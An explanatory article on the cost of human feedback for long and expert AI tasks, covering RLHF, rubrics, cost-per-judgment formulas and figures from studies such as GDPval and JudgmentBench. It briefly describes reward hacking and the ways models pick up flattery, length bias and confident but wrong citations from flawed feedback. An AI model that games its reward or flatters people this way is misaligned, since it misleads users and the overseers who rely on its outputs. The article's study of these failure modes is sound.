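# The Labor Economics of Human Feedback for Long and Expert Tasks

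## What are people paid to do when they give feedback on AI output?

Human feedback means people's judgments of what an AI model has produced. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, buy these judgments in bulk, using some to train their models and others to measure how good the models have become. They need them because a language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet, which is a different skill from answering a question truthfully and usefully. Nobody can write a formula for "a good answer" that a computer could maximize, so companies use people's choices instead, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method. A labeler is someone paid to judge, correct or write this material, and each paid assessment is a judgment, whether it takes ten seconds or most of a day.

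### From one choice to a new model

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot what to do about a landlord who has kept the whole deposit. The chatbot drafts two answers. Answer A is short and gives the correct legal deadline for returning a deposit. Answer B gives the same deadline and usefully advises the tenant to demand an itemized list of deductions, but it bases most of its argument on a statute that covers only commercial leases. A labeler who knows landlord and tenant law reads both and picks A.

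A comparison is a judgment of which of two outputs for the same request is better. The developer stores the request, the winning output and the losing one. The winner only has to be better than the loser, and Lambert notes that models can still learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong. Developers pay for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

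A single choice teaches a model almost nothing. Tens of thousands of them can train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics that Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, dates to 1952. If the reward model gives the two answers scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is

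P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make these predictions fit the labelers' recorded choices as closely as possible.

People take no part in the remaining steps. The language model writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model toward answers that score well. A penalty for differing too much from the starting model limits how much it can exploit quirks in the scoring. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

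The standard account of this work comes from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts (requests put to the model). The final stage of training used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Labelers ranked four to nine answers at once to get more out of each reading, since ranking four answers gives six pairs to compare and ranking nine gives 36. Labelers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

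The reward model in that project predicted its labelers' choices imperfectly, though perhaps no worse than another labeler would. The labelers who supplied the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a side experiment, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labelers 70% of the time.

### The four products

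Comparisons are one of four things that developers buy from labelers.

| Product | What the labeler hands over | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A choice between two outputs, sometimes with a strength of preference | Training, through a reward model; also evaluation |
| Example answer | A good answer, written by the labeler | Training, by imitation |
| Rubric | A list of criteria for one task, usually with points | Evaluation and, more recently, training |
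| Graded test result | A verdict on a model's output for a task in a fixed test | Evaluation |

Models are usually trained on example answers before they are trained on comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues collected about 13,000 prompts with example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which gave the later stages a model whose answers were worth comparing. People are still paid to write such examples. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in this line of work for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) published in translation. Some of them write ideal answers, which the industry calls golden outputs. Others write out every step that led to the answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud.

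In a rubric for the deposit question, a lawyer might write three criteria: 9 points if the answer states the legal deadline, 5 if it tells the tenant to demand an itemized list, and minus 8 if it relies on the commercial-lease statute. An AI judge, a language model that grades in place of a person, then marks each criterion as met or unmet. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the points for each positive criterion the answer meets and the size of each penalty it avoids, then divides by the total possible, which is 22 here. Answer A states the deadline and avoids the wrong statute, so it scores (9 + 8) / 22, or 0.77. Answer B meets both positive criteria but relies on the wrong statute, so it scores (9 + 5) / 22, or 0.64.

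Real rubrics are longer. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 legal and finance professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with a median of 17 criteria for a legal task. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10 and tests one thing, so that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. For *LexRubric* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues had Chinese legal experts first write a reference answer to each question and then build the rubric from it. The experts do their work at the start, and an AI judge can then apply the rubric to any number of answers without a human reading them. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) compares the job to designing the bar exam.

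Both of those projects use rubrics to test models. The rubric score can also replace a reward model's score as the reward in training, a use that came later, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026). In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried it on medical questions. They trained one copy of a small model on marks out of ten that an AI judge gave without a rubric, and another on marks the same judge gave using a rubric for each question. The copy trained with rubrics did up to 31% better, in relative terms, on a medical test with criteria written by physicians. Language models wrote the training rubrics from reference answers, so the result supports using rubrics more than paying experts to write them.

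Developers pay for graded tests to find out how good a model is, and the grading can be slow. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a test built from real work in 44 occupations. For the 220 published tasks, people from the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked unlabeled pieces of finished work, some by models and one by a human professional. Graders make the same kind of comparison for training, but here their choices were used to calculate each model's win rate against the human. For each model, graders made nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in all, and the average comparison took over an hour. That is roughly a working year of professional time per model, or less if graders ranked several pieces in one sitting.

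### What "long" and "expert" add

The labor cost of a judgment is the hours it takes multiplied by the hourly wage, and long material raises the hours. At 250 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a labeler reads a 300-word answer in a little over a minute. Two summaries of a 90,000-word novel may be just as short, but judging which is more faithful requires reading the novel, which takes six hours. Answers about contracts can also take long to check, since an answer about one clause may depend on a definition sixty pages earlier. So can the logs of AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, opening files and running programs as they go. A log can cover hours of work, with the one bad step somewhere in the middle. The reading can at least be reused, since a labeler who has finished the novel can judge ten summaries of it.

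Expert material raises the wage. A task is expert here if a lay reader cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, however long they look. Participants in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) could not tell an AI model's medical answers from doctors' answers, and they rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' on every measure, including validity and trustworthiness. More reading time would probably not have helped them much. For such tasks, the developer needs an expert labeler, someone hired for professional knowledge, and has to compete with what that person earns elsewhere. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

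Screening also adds to the cost. Patwardhan and colleagues required experts to have at least four years in their occupation, then go through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Their experts averaged 14 years of experience.

A document can be long but easy to check, like a holiday itinerary, or short but hard, like a drug dosage. Feedback costs the most when a document is both long and hard, because the reviewer works more hours at a higher wage. The tasks in *GDPval* take a professional seven hours on average and include up to 38 reference files, and only someone from the same occupation can judge the result.

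### Developer, vendor, labeler

Most developers hire labelers through a vendor, a company that finds and manages labelers and sells their work. Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the technical report published with the model) that it "partners with data work platforms to engage workers" to choose between outputs, evaluate safety and deliberately try to make models misbehave. ConductAtlas, a site that archives such clauses, reproduces the passage.

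The developer and vendor start by agreeing on a contract and a long instruction document, which set out what counts as a better answer and what to do in awkward cases. Lambert says a typical contract for comparisons runs about six weeks, with a batch of data each week. The developer often throws out much of the early batches while the two sides work out what they want. Comparisons train a model best when the outputs being compared come from that model or a closely related one, so a developer cannot stockpile them a year ahead, and a late batch may be of little use. Example answers stay useful longer because they do not depend on what the current model writes.

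Labelers at the far end of the chain see little beyond the task itself. One worker Dzieza interviewed joined a project in which several hundred people were writing questions, ideal answers and rubrics, spending several hours on each task. Other workers then reviewed what they wrote. Managers called the customer only "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training or for what purpose. Projects have code names, and contracts forbid labelers who guess the client's name from sharing it even with colleagues. Secrecy protects the developer's plans, but it also means the person judging an answer may not know who will rely on it.

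### From rating short answers to writing the test

RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. By 2020 researchers were applying it to text summaries, and by 2022 to chatbot requests of all kinds, with small teams of screened contractors ranking mostly short answers. This made chatbots fluent and agreeable, but by around the start of 2025, according to Dzieza, people in the industry worried that models trained on such ratings had become very good at sounding clever without being reliable enough to use. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code to see whether it works. Developers tried to create similar tests for work that has no such check, paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what makes a good financial analysis or piece of advertising copy. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods,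 covers the technical side of this shift, including training runs that use expert-written criteria where no automatic check exists. Labelers in 2026 still compare answers, but their job is increasingly to write the tests. Besides criteria, they write "stumpers", requests designed to make a model fail. Some spend days role-playing a whole office, producing a hundred or more emails, minutes and forecasts for an invented company so that a model can practice working there.

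### Faults that nobody notices

The quality of these judgments matters for oversight, the effort to keep AI models doing what people intend, because training corrects only the faults that show up in a judgment. In the tenant example, a labeler without legal training sees that answer B is longer and contains one more piece of good advice, but can't tell that it cites the wrong statute, and so picks B. If enough others do the same on similar questions, the reward model gives high scores to confident citations whether or not they apply, and the next model produces more of them, even though nobody involved was careless.

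Researchers have documented milder versions of this. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery among the biases that pass from labelers into models. Gunjal and colleagues tried rubrics partly because reward models tend to rely on such surface features. Length is easy to measure and correct for, but a wrong statute is hard to detect or fix without someone who knows the law.

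Evaluation may miss the same faults as training if the same sort of people do both. The contractors who trained InstructGPT also carried out its main evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues also brought in a separate group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. That is decent evidence that the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 individuals, but weaker evidence about faults that both groups would overlook. The researchers wrote that their procedure aligns the model with "a specific group of people" rather than with human values in general.

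With rubrics, the problem arises earlier, when the expert decides which criteria to write down. If a lawyer in a hurry left out the third criterion for the deposit question, the one about the commercial-lease statute, 14 points would remain. Answer A would score 9 out of 14, or 0.64, and answer B would score 1.00. The AI judge would have applied the rubric correctly to both, but training on those scores would push the model toward B.

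## What does one judgment cost when the work is long or expert?

Recruiters advertise pay by the hour, but a developer needs to know what it pays for each judgment it can use. That figure is the cost per accepted judgment: everything spent on the work, including the vendor's markup, review and discarded judgments, divided by the number of judgments kept. As a formula:

C = [k·t·w·(1 + m) + q] / y

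Here k is the number of labelers who judge each item, t the hours each of them spends on it, w their hourly pay, m the vendor's markup as a fraction of that pay, q the cost of reviewing the item, and y the share of judgments the developer keeps.

Suppose one labeler spends an hour on a comparison at $100 an hour. The vendor adds 40%, so the developer pays $140 for the labor, and a reviewer's check costs another $20. If the developer throws out one judgment in five, the usable share y is 0.8, and each usable judgment costs $160 / 0.8 = $200. Of that, $125 goes to labelers, $50 to the vendor and $25 to reviewers.

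Halving the wage to $50 an hour cuts the cost by less than half, from $200 to $112.50, because the reviewer still costs $20. If the cheaper labelers do worse work and the developer can keep only 45% of it, the cost returns to $200. At the original wage, asking three labelers instead of one raises the cost to $550.

The formula omits training time, which matters on small projects. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), three engineers each had a two-hour training session before comparing 40 pairs of plans and code for testing AI agents. At the measured average of 68 minutes a pair, 40 pairs take about 45 hours, so the training added around 4% to the time. With ten pairs, it would have added 18%.

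### Sharing the reading

With long material, a labeler may spend most of the time on a source that all the outputs have in common. Say the source takes 60 minutes to read and each output takes 10. Judging two outputs takes 80 minutes and gives one comparison. Judging four takes 100 minutes, and four outputs make six pairs, so each comparison takes about 17 minutes. At $100 an hour, the labor for one comparison drops from $133 to $28. In general, if the source takes S minutes and each of n outputs takes o minutes,

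minutes per comparison = (S + n·o) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The time grows in proportion to n, but the number of pairs grows roughly with its square.

The six comparisons are not independent. If a labeler ranks A over B and B over C, then A over C follows, and recording it adds nothing. A ranking of four outputs picks one of 24 possible orders, which carries at most about 4.6 bits of information (one bit is the information in a fair coin flip), while six unrelated choices could carry six bits. Errors are also correlated, because a labeler who misreads a clause on page 12 carries the mistake into every pair it affects. And all six comparisons concern the same document, so a reward model trains on one contract rather than six.

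InstructGPT's reward model overfit in a single pass when researchers shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset. It learned the particular examples rather than the general pattern, so the researchers switched to training it on all the pairs from one prompt together.

Part of the apparent saving also comes from counting pairs, since two outputs make one pair and four make six. Even with no source to read, ranking four outputs instead of two would cut the time per pair from 20 minutes to under 7. Time per output judged is a more conservative measure. In the example, it falls from 40 minutes to 25, a saving of about three-eighths, compared with about four-fifths for time per pair.

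In the agent study, Zhou and colleagues told their engineers to spend 15 to 20 minutes on the agent's code and logs, then 20 to 30 minutes on each of the two outputs. The midpoints add up to 67.5 minutes, almost exactly what the engineers took. A third output would have raised the total to about 92 minutes and produced three comparisons at about 31 minutes each. But the shared code and logs took only about a quarter of the 67.5 minutes, so there was less reading to save than in the example.

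Earlier studies of book and story summaries faced a worse form of the problem. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) avoided most of the reading by having a model summarize short passages and then summarize the summaries, so labelers could judge a step without having read the whole book. *SQuALITY* (Wang, Pang et al., 2022) hired contractors to read short stories and summarize them, and collected five summaries per story to spread the cost of reading. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang et al., 2024) hired people who had already read the books. It paid $5,200 for verdicts on 3,158 claims in AI-written summaries of 26 books, or about $1.65 a claim and $200 a book.

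The *FABLES* price is low because it excludes the hours annotators had already spent reading the novels for pleasure. That works for recent novels, but it won't work for a 200-page credit agreement, which annotators would have to be paid to read.

### Expert work is cheap when it is short

Comparing two short texts takes minutes, and the time varies widely between readers. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people each compared 60 pairs of stories of roughly 500 words, rating them on six dimensions. The median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for the fastest person to 418 for the slowest. Reading the thousand words in a pair would take four minutes at an ordinary speed, but the researchers attributed the fast times to training in literary analysis and saw no sign of rushing. At the same hourly wage, the slowest reader would cost nearly four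 times as much per pair as the fastest.

For ordinary chat answers, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a judgment at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

Hiring a professional does not by itself raise the price much. For *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of Korean legal questions and answers, researchers paid each legal expert about $75 to revise 20 items and evaluate 60 more, or about 94 cents per item. They estimated that the work would take two and a half hours, which is under two minutes per item and about $30 an hour. If it had taken five hours, the price per item would have been the same, but the experts would have earned only about $15 an hour.

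In *LexPilot* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues paid Chinese legal experts $15 an hour to review 800 short, AI-written legal consultations, which took each expert 15 hours. If each expert read all 800, a review took a little over a minute and cost 28 cents. *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well search systems handle expert-level questions, reports a base rate of $7 an hour and an average of four minutes to check a question's labels, which comes to 47 cents per question.

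All three were academic projects, and they paid far less than American professionals can now get. An attorney paid the $400 an hour that recruiters advertised in October 2026 would cost about $12.50 per *KoBLEX* item. That is 13 times what *KoBLEX* paid, but still a small sum for a legal opinion.

### Research reports and agent logs

AI "deep research" systems search the web or the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts through the freelance platform Upwork to judge such reports. Four had doctorates, and the average pay was $31 an hour. For each judgment, an expert read three reports answering the same question and ranked them, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes and cost about $24.50 in pay. Ranking three reports gives three pairwise comparisons, so each comparison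 cost around $8.

In a more thorough version, the experts also flagged irrelevant passages, rated how completely each report covered the question, and checked five to eight central claims in each report against the evidence it cited. The time rose to 90 minutes and the cost to $15.50 a pair. The cheaper ranking recorded an expert's overall impression, and the expert could rank a report first without opening any of its citations.

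Two experts ranked each set of reports in the main study, and they agreed on only 55% of pairs. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other named a winner. With half credit for those cases, the figure is 82.9%. If a developer kept only the pairs on which both experts agreed, k would be 2 and y would be 0.55, and the labor cost of a usable comparison would rise from $8 to about $30.

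Agreement also depended on which systems were compared. It rose substantially when the researchers restricted the data to three systems of clearly different quality. A developer choosing between two versions of its own model is usually comparing outputs of similar quality, so it should expect to pay more for each comparison on which its experts agree.

In *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), three trained experts independently compared pairs of research reports on eight aspects of their logic, such as whether the evidence supported the main claims. The pay was about $28 per annotated pair. If that covered all three experts, each received a little over $9, close to the cost in the medal study. If each expert received about $28, the pair cost about $84.

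The time a judgment takes also depends on what annotators have to do. In *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), annotators compared two human-written peer reviews of a scientific paper. They had to find conflicting passages, grade how serious each conflict was and write an explanation, which took 30 to 40 minutes per pair of reviews. The researchers paid by the hour because the work varied so much from pair to pair.

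Evidence on agent logs is thinner. The engineers in the agent study judged the plans and code for testing each agent, with the agent's log as background. The logs averaged 145 recorded events and ran up to about 350. At an assumed $100 an hour, the engineers' 68 minutes would cost $113 each, or $340 for all three. All three chose the same overall winner in 32 of 40 cases. One of the two methods was plainly better, which made the verdict easy even though the reading was long. Judging the log of an agent that had worked for several hours could take much longer than the 15 to 20 minutes these engineers had for the background material.

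### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from real work in 44 occupations, has the best-documented costs for judging long professional work. Graders had to rank unlabeled pieces of work and justify their choices in detail. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognizable habits and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The average comparison took over an hour, but monitoring software recorded an average of 109 minutes for a grader's first grading of a task. Later gradings are probably faster partly because the grader already knows the request and the files.

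Patwardhan and colleagues priced those 109 minutes at $86, or about $47 an hour, using the median US wage for each occupation. They warned that this probably understates the market cost of such experienced people. Doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes and cost $361 by the same method, about four times as much as checking the work.

The 1,980 comparisons behind a single model's score would cost around $94,000 at one hour each and median wages, or less if one reading served several comparisons. At the advertised attorney rate of $400 an hour, a first grading of 109 minutes costs about $727. A one-hour comparison costs $400 at that rate, or $725 including the effects of the markup, review cost and acceptance rate from the opening example. The attorney figures apply to legal tasks and not to the whole test, because most of the 44 occupations pay much less than law.

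Two human experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time. Two graders who always named a winner by flipping a coin would agree on half the items, so the humans are 21 points above chance and the automated grader is 16 points above. OpenAI offers the automated grader because expert grading is expensive, but it still recommends the experts, and the automated grader does not cover all of the published tasks.

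Grades can change with the grader. When other experts regraded tasks that GPT-5 had lost to the human professional, they said the model's work was better in 23% of their ratings.

The cost of checking also limits how much money a model can save. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who tries a model once, checks the result, and redoes the task if the result is not good enough. With a model cost M, a review cost of $86 and a probability p that the model's work is better than the human's, the expected cost is

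M + $86 + (1 − p) × $361

Before any checking, GPT-5's work cost less than a dollar, 474 times cheaper than the professional's $361. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons, so the expected cost of trying it first, including checking, was about $307, or 1.18 times cheaper than using the professional alone. GPT-4o won 12.5%, and trying it first cost more than using the professional alone.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025, and work from later models needs less redoing. But a professional's check still costs $86, so even a model that always won would cut costs by a factor of only about four if every piece of work were checked. The calculation leaves out the cost of a disastrous mistake that the check misses.

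A newer test of the same kind uses no human comparisons. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes 130 tasks from Surge AI, a vendor of labelers' work. A professional would need an estimated 13.6 hours on average for the healthcare tasks and 16.6 for the finance tasks. Professionals wrote the tasks, and each task has a rubric. An AI judge opens the finished files and decides whether they meet each criterion. With 30 model configurations and five attempts at each task, the judge had up to 19,500 attempts to grade. Experts grading them at GDPval's 109 minutes each would have needed about 35,000 hours, more than 17 years of full-time work for one person. At $86 each, the grading would have cost about $1.7 million. The real figures would probably be higher, because these tasks take about twice as long as GDPval's.

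An AI judge costs very little by comparison. In *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), one checked a research report against about 306 criteria for an average of $0.27. To test the judge, two people independently labeled each of 3,695 criteria from 12 reports, and a third settled disagreements. If each label took 30 seconds, the two initial labels alone would take more than five hours per report, or about $159 at the medal study's rate of $31 an hour.

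### The costs side by side

The table lists the human costs from lowest to highest. "Paid" means the figure comes from what a project spent on a known number of items. "Imputed" means a reported time multiplied by a reported wage. "Estimated" means at least one number is an assumption. Times and costs are per labeler unless the table notes otherwise.

| Judgment | Time | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
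| Pair of chat answers, Liu and colleagues | not given | $0.10–$0.70 | Paid |
| Short legal consultation, Zhang and colleagues | about 1 min | $0.28 | Estimated |
| Labels for an expert-level question, *MRMR* | 4 min | $0.47 | Imputed |
| Legal question and answer, *KoBLEX* | about 2 min | $0.94 | Paid |
| One claim in a book summary, *FABLES* | not given; book already read | $1.65 | Paid |
| Pair of research reports, from a ranking of three, Hwang and colleagues | 15–17 min | $8 | Imputed |
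| The same, with detailed checks | 30 min | $15.50 | Imputed |
| Pair of research reports, three experts, Zhao and colleagues | not given | $28, or $84 if paid to each expert | Paid |
| First grading of a GDPval task, Patwardhan and colleagues | 109 min | $86 | Imputed, at median US wages |
| Pair of agent evaluations, Zhou and colleagues | 68 min | $113 | Estimated, at $100 an hour |
| One-hour comparison by a US attorney | 60 min | $400 | Estimated, at an advertised rate |

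Time explains more of this spread than pay does. The Korean legal experts and the readers of research reports earned almost the same, about $30 an hour, but the legal experts judged an item in under two minutes for 94 cents, while the readers spent most of an hour on three reports for $24.50. The time for one sitting in the table ranges from about a minute to nearly two hours, a factor of around 100. Excluding rows that rely on an assumed or advertised wage, hourly pay ranges from $7 to $47, a factor of about seven. Including the attorney at $400 an hour raises that factor to nearly 60, so for legal work in late 2026 the wage matters almost as much as the hours.

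Most of these figures cover only the labeler's time. The cost per accepted judgment also includes the vendor's markup and the discarded work. With the 40% markup and 80% acceptance rate of the opening example, it is 1.75 times the labor cost, excluding the cost of review. The $8 comparison of research reports becomes $14, and the $86 grading becomes about $150. The multiplier is higher in the first weeks of a contract, when developers often throw out much of what they receive. If they accept only 40% of the judgments, it is 3.5, and the same grading costs about $300.

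## Is it cheaper to compare two outputs or to score them with a rubric?

Comparing is cheaper when a developer has only a few outputs to judge, because the developer pays for each comparison separately, while most of a rubric's cost comes from writing it.

### The break-even point

Suppose a developer keeps improving a model and wants to judge each new version's answer to the same legal request. It can pay a lawyer c dollars to compare each new answer with a fixed reference answer. Or it can pay F dollars once for a rubric, then s dollars each time an AI judge applies it. For N answers, comparisons cost N·c and the rubric costs F + N·s. The two are equal when

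N = F / (c − s)

Machine scoring costs a few cents at most per criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a cost of $130.06 for 5,586 single-criterion verdicts on long research reports, or 2.3 cents each. On other texts, the language models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cost between 0.04 and 0.4 cents per verdict.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed lawyers as they compared answers and scored them with rubrics. A comparison took a median of 1.92 minutes, which costs $4 at $125 an hour. The rubrics had 13 criteria on average, so an AI judge could apply one for about 30 cents. Assuming a lawyer needs two hours to write such a rubric, it costs $250 and pays for itself after 68 answers. If each comparison takes an hour, as in GDPval, the rubric pays for itself by the third answer.

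The wage nearly cancels out when the same people write the rubrics and make the comparisons. Because s is so small, the break-even number is roughly the time to write the rubric divided by the time to make one comparison. Rubrics therefore pay off fastest on long material, although the rubric's writer has to read that material too.

Large tests can reuse a rubric many times. For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), bankers, consultants and lawyers recruited through the vendor Mercor wrote 480 tasks with rubrics averaging four criteria. Eight AI agents attempted every task eight times, so each rubric was used on 64 outputs, for a total of 30,720. The AI judge matched the experts on 98.5% of 747 verdicts. The criteria were easy to check because they covered only what an answer had to contain to count as complete, often a single correct figure.

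The formula assumes that a rubric score and a comparison are equally good at identifying the better answer. For the lawyers, they weren't.

### Fifty-one lawyers try both

Yang and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US firms and took part pro bono. The vendor Snorkel AI supplied the other 40 and typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour. The 30 tasks came from a private test built by Harvey, a legal AI company, and included revising an indemnification clause and analyzing a deposition.

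For each task, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers with "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. A lawyer received one answer at each quality level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared every pair, then switched methods for the next task.

The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in about 242 hours. The researchers valued this time at $48,500, counting law-firm time at $1,000 an hour and Snorkel's at $125. Those rates imply that the law firms contributed about 21 of the hours but 43% of the value. If all the time were valued at $125 an hour, the total would be about $30,000.

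A rubric score took a median of 4.73 minutes, about two and a half times as long as a comparison. But if every pair is compared, this advantage shrinks as the number of answers grows. Six answers make 15 pairs, and at the median times, 15 comparisons take about as long as six rubric scores. A developer can save time by comparing only some of the pairs.

The comparisons also matched the intended order of quality much more closely. For each task, the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments to rank the three quality levels, then calculated the rank correlation between that ranking and the intended one. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The average was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

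The gap is much smaller for individual judgments. Lawyers preferred the higher-quality answer in 66.9% of comparisons and scored it higher on the rubric 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half. Pooling widens the gap. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If 17 votes are independent and each is right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only 64% of the time. The individual figures are more relevant to a developer that can afford one lawyer per question instead of 17.

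The rubrics did badly partly because their criteria usually failed to separate the answers. In about three-quarters of cases, two answers of different quality earned the same points on a criterion. Most of the criteria that Yang and colleagues examined in detail were about completeness, and a weaker answer can mention all the right points while handling them less well. Better rubrics might have narrowed the gap.

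### Length and skimming

The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, and excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, so they did not always choose the longer answer, but length could still have influenced them.

To find out how much, the researchers had a model rewrite the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one, then asked 12 of the original lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Suppose being longer helps an answer by L points and being shorter hurts it by the same amount, while everything else about the answers contributes Q points. Then

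70.3 = 50 + Q + L  and  43.7 = 50 + Q − L

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About 66% of the original 20.3-point lead over chance went with length. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval for the remaining share running from 6% to 57%.

With length balanced, the model implies that the excellent answer would win 57% of comparisons, slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the rubric scores were not corrected for length and the follow-up used fewer lawyers. Some of the length effect may also not be bias, since a careful legal answer needs more words to cover more exceptions, and rewriting an answer to be longer may have improved it.

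The lawyers seem to have skimmed the answers they compared. At 250 words a minute, a lawyer could read 480 words in the median comparison time of 1.92 minutes, but in half of the pairs one answer was longer than the other by more than about 595 words. Each answer appeared in two comparisons, so a lawyer could read it the first time and only glance at it the second, but three comparisons at the median time still total less than six minutes for three answers. Some source documents were over 100 pages long, and the instructions allowed lawyers to skim or search them. Rubric scoring was not very thorough either, at about 22 seconds per criterion.

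Lawyers who spent longer than the median time on comparisons chose the intended answer in 70.8% of cases, against 64.9% for the faster half, while rubric results barely changed with time spent. Some of the time saved by using comparisons therefore probably came with lower accuracy. Comparisons may still use lawyers' attention more efficiently, because people find it easier to compare two things than to score either one.

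Using prompts to define quality also makes the results harder to interpret. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience chose the intended answer in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years did so in 74.3%. The senior lawyers may have been worse judges, or they may have disagreed with what the model produced as an excellent answer. The study also planted no specific errors, such as a statute that does not apply, so it can't show which method would catch one.

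All eight AI judges in the study also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. With a rubric, GPT-5.4 ranked the intended answer higher only 42.7% of the time, which is worse than chance, because better answers also lost more points to penalties. Cheaper scoring doesn't save money on tasks like these if it ranks the answers in the wrong order.

### What a tested rubric costs

A developer can test a rubric before relying on it. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at Canvas Medical, a health records company that was evaluating its own software for turning recorded appointments into chart notes. For each case, one of twenty clinicians read three to five notes, marked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric. An AI judge then used the rubric to score both notes three times each. The rubric passed only if the best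 note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest.

The clinicians spent 919 hours writing 5,797 rubrics, and just over half passed. By the researchers' cost count, 3,108 were accepted, which works out to 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, including the time spent on those that failed. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $29.50 each. The researchers used only 1,646 of the accepted rubrics, two for each of 823 cases, which raises the figures to 33 minutes and $56 per rubric used.

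The rubrics were good value even at $56 each, because each was used to score 70 notes, ten from each of seven versions of the software. That put the cost of writing a rubric at 80 cents per note. If clinicians could compare notes as quickly as the lawyers compared answers, a rubric would break even at 19 notes.

OpenAI's o3 wrote a rubric for each of the 823 cases for about $14 in total, or 2 cents each, far less than the clinicians' rubrics cost. Shah and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure whether o3's rubrics ranked notes in the same order as the clinicians' rubrics. Tau is the share of pairs of notes that two rubrics put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives the range of median tau values across versions of the software.

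| Software versions | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

On the later versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's about as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. But much of the gap closed because the clinicians agreed with each other less than before. As the notes improved, their median score rose from about 84% to 95%, and at least a quarter of them now scored 100%. One clinician described looking for "a distinction without meaningful difference." When nearly every note scores well, the order depends on tiny differences, so any two rubrics will disagree more often, which Shah and colleagues call ceiling compression.

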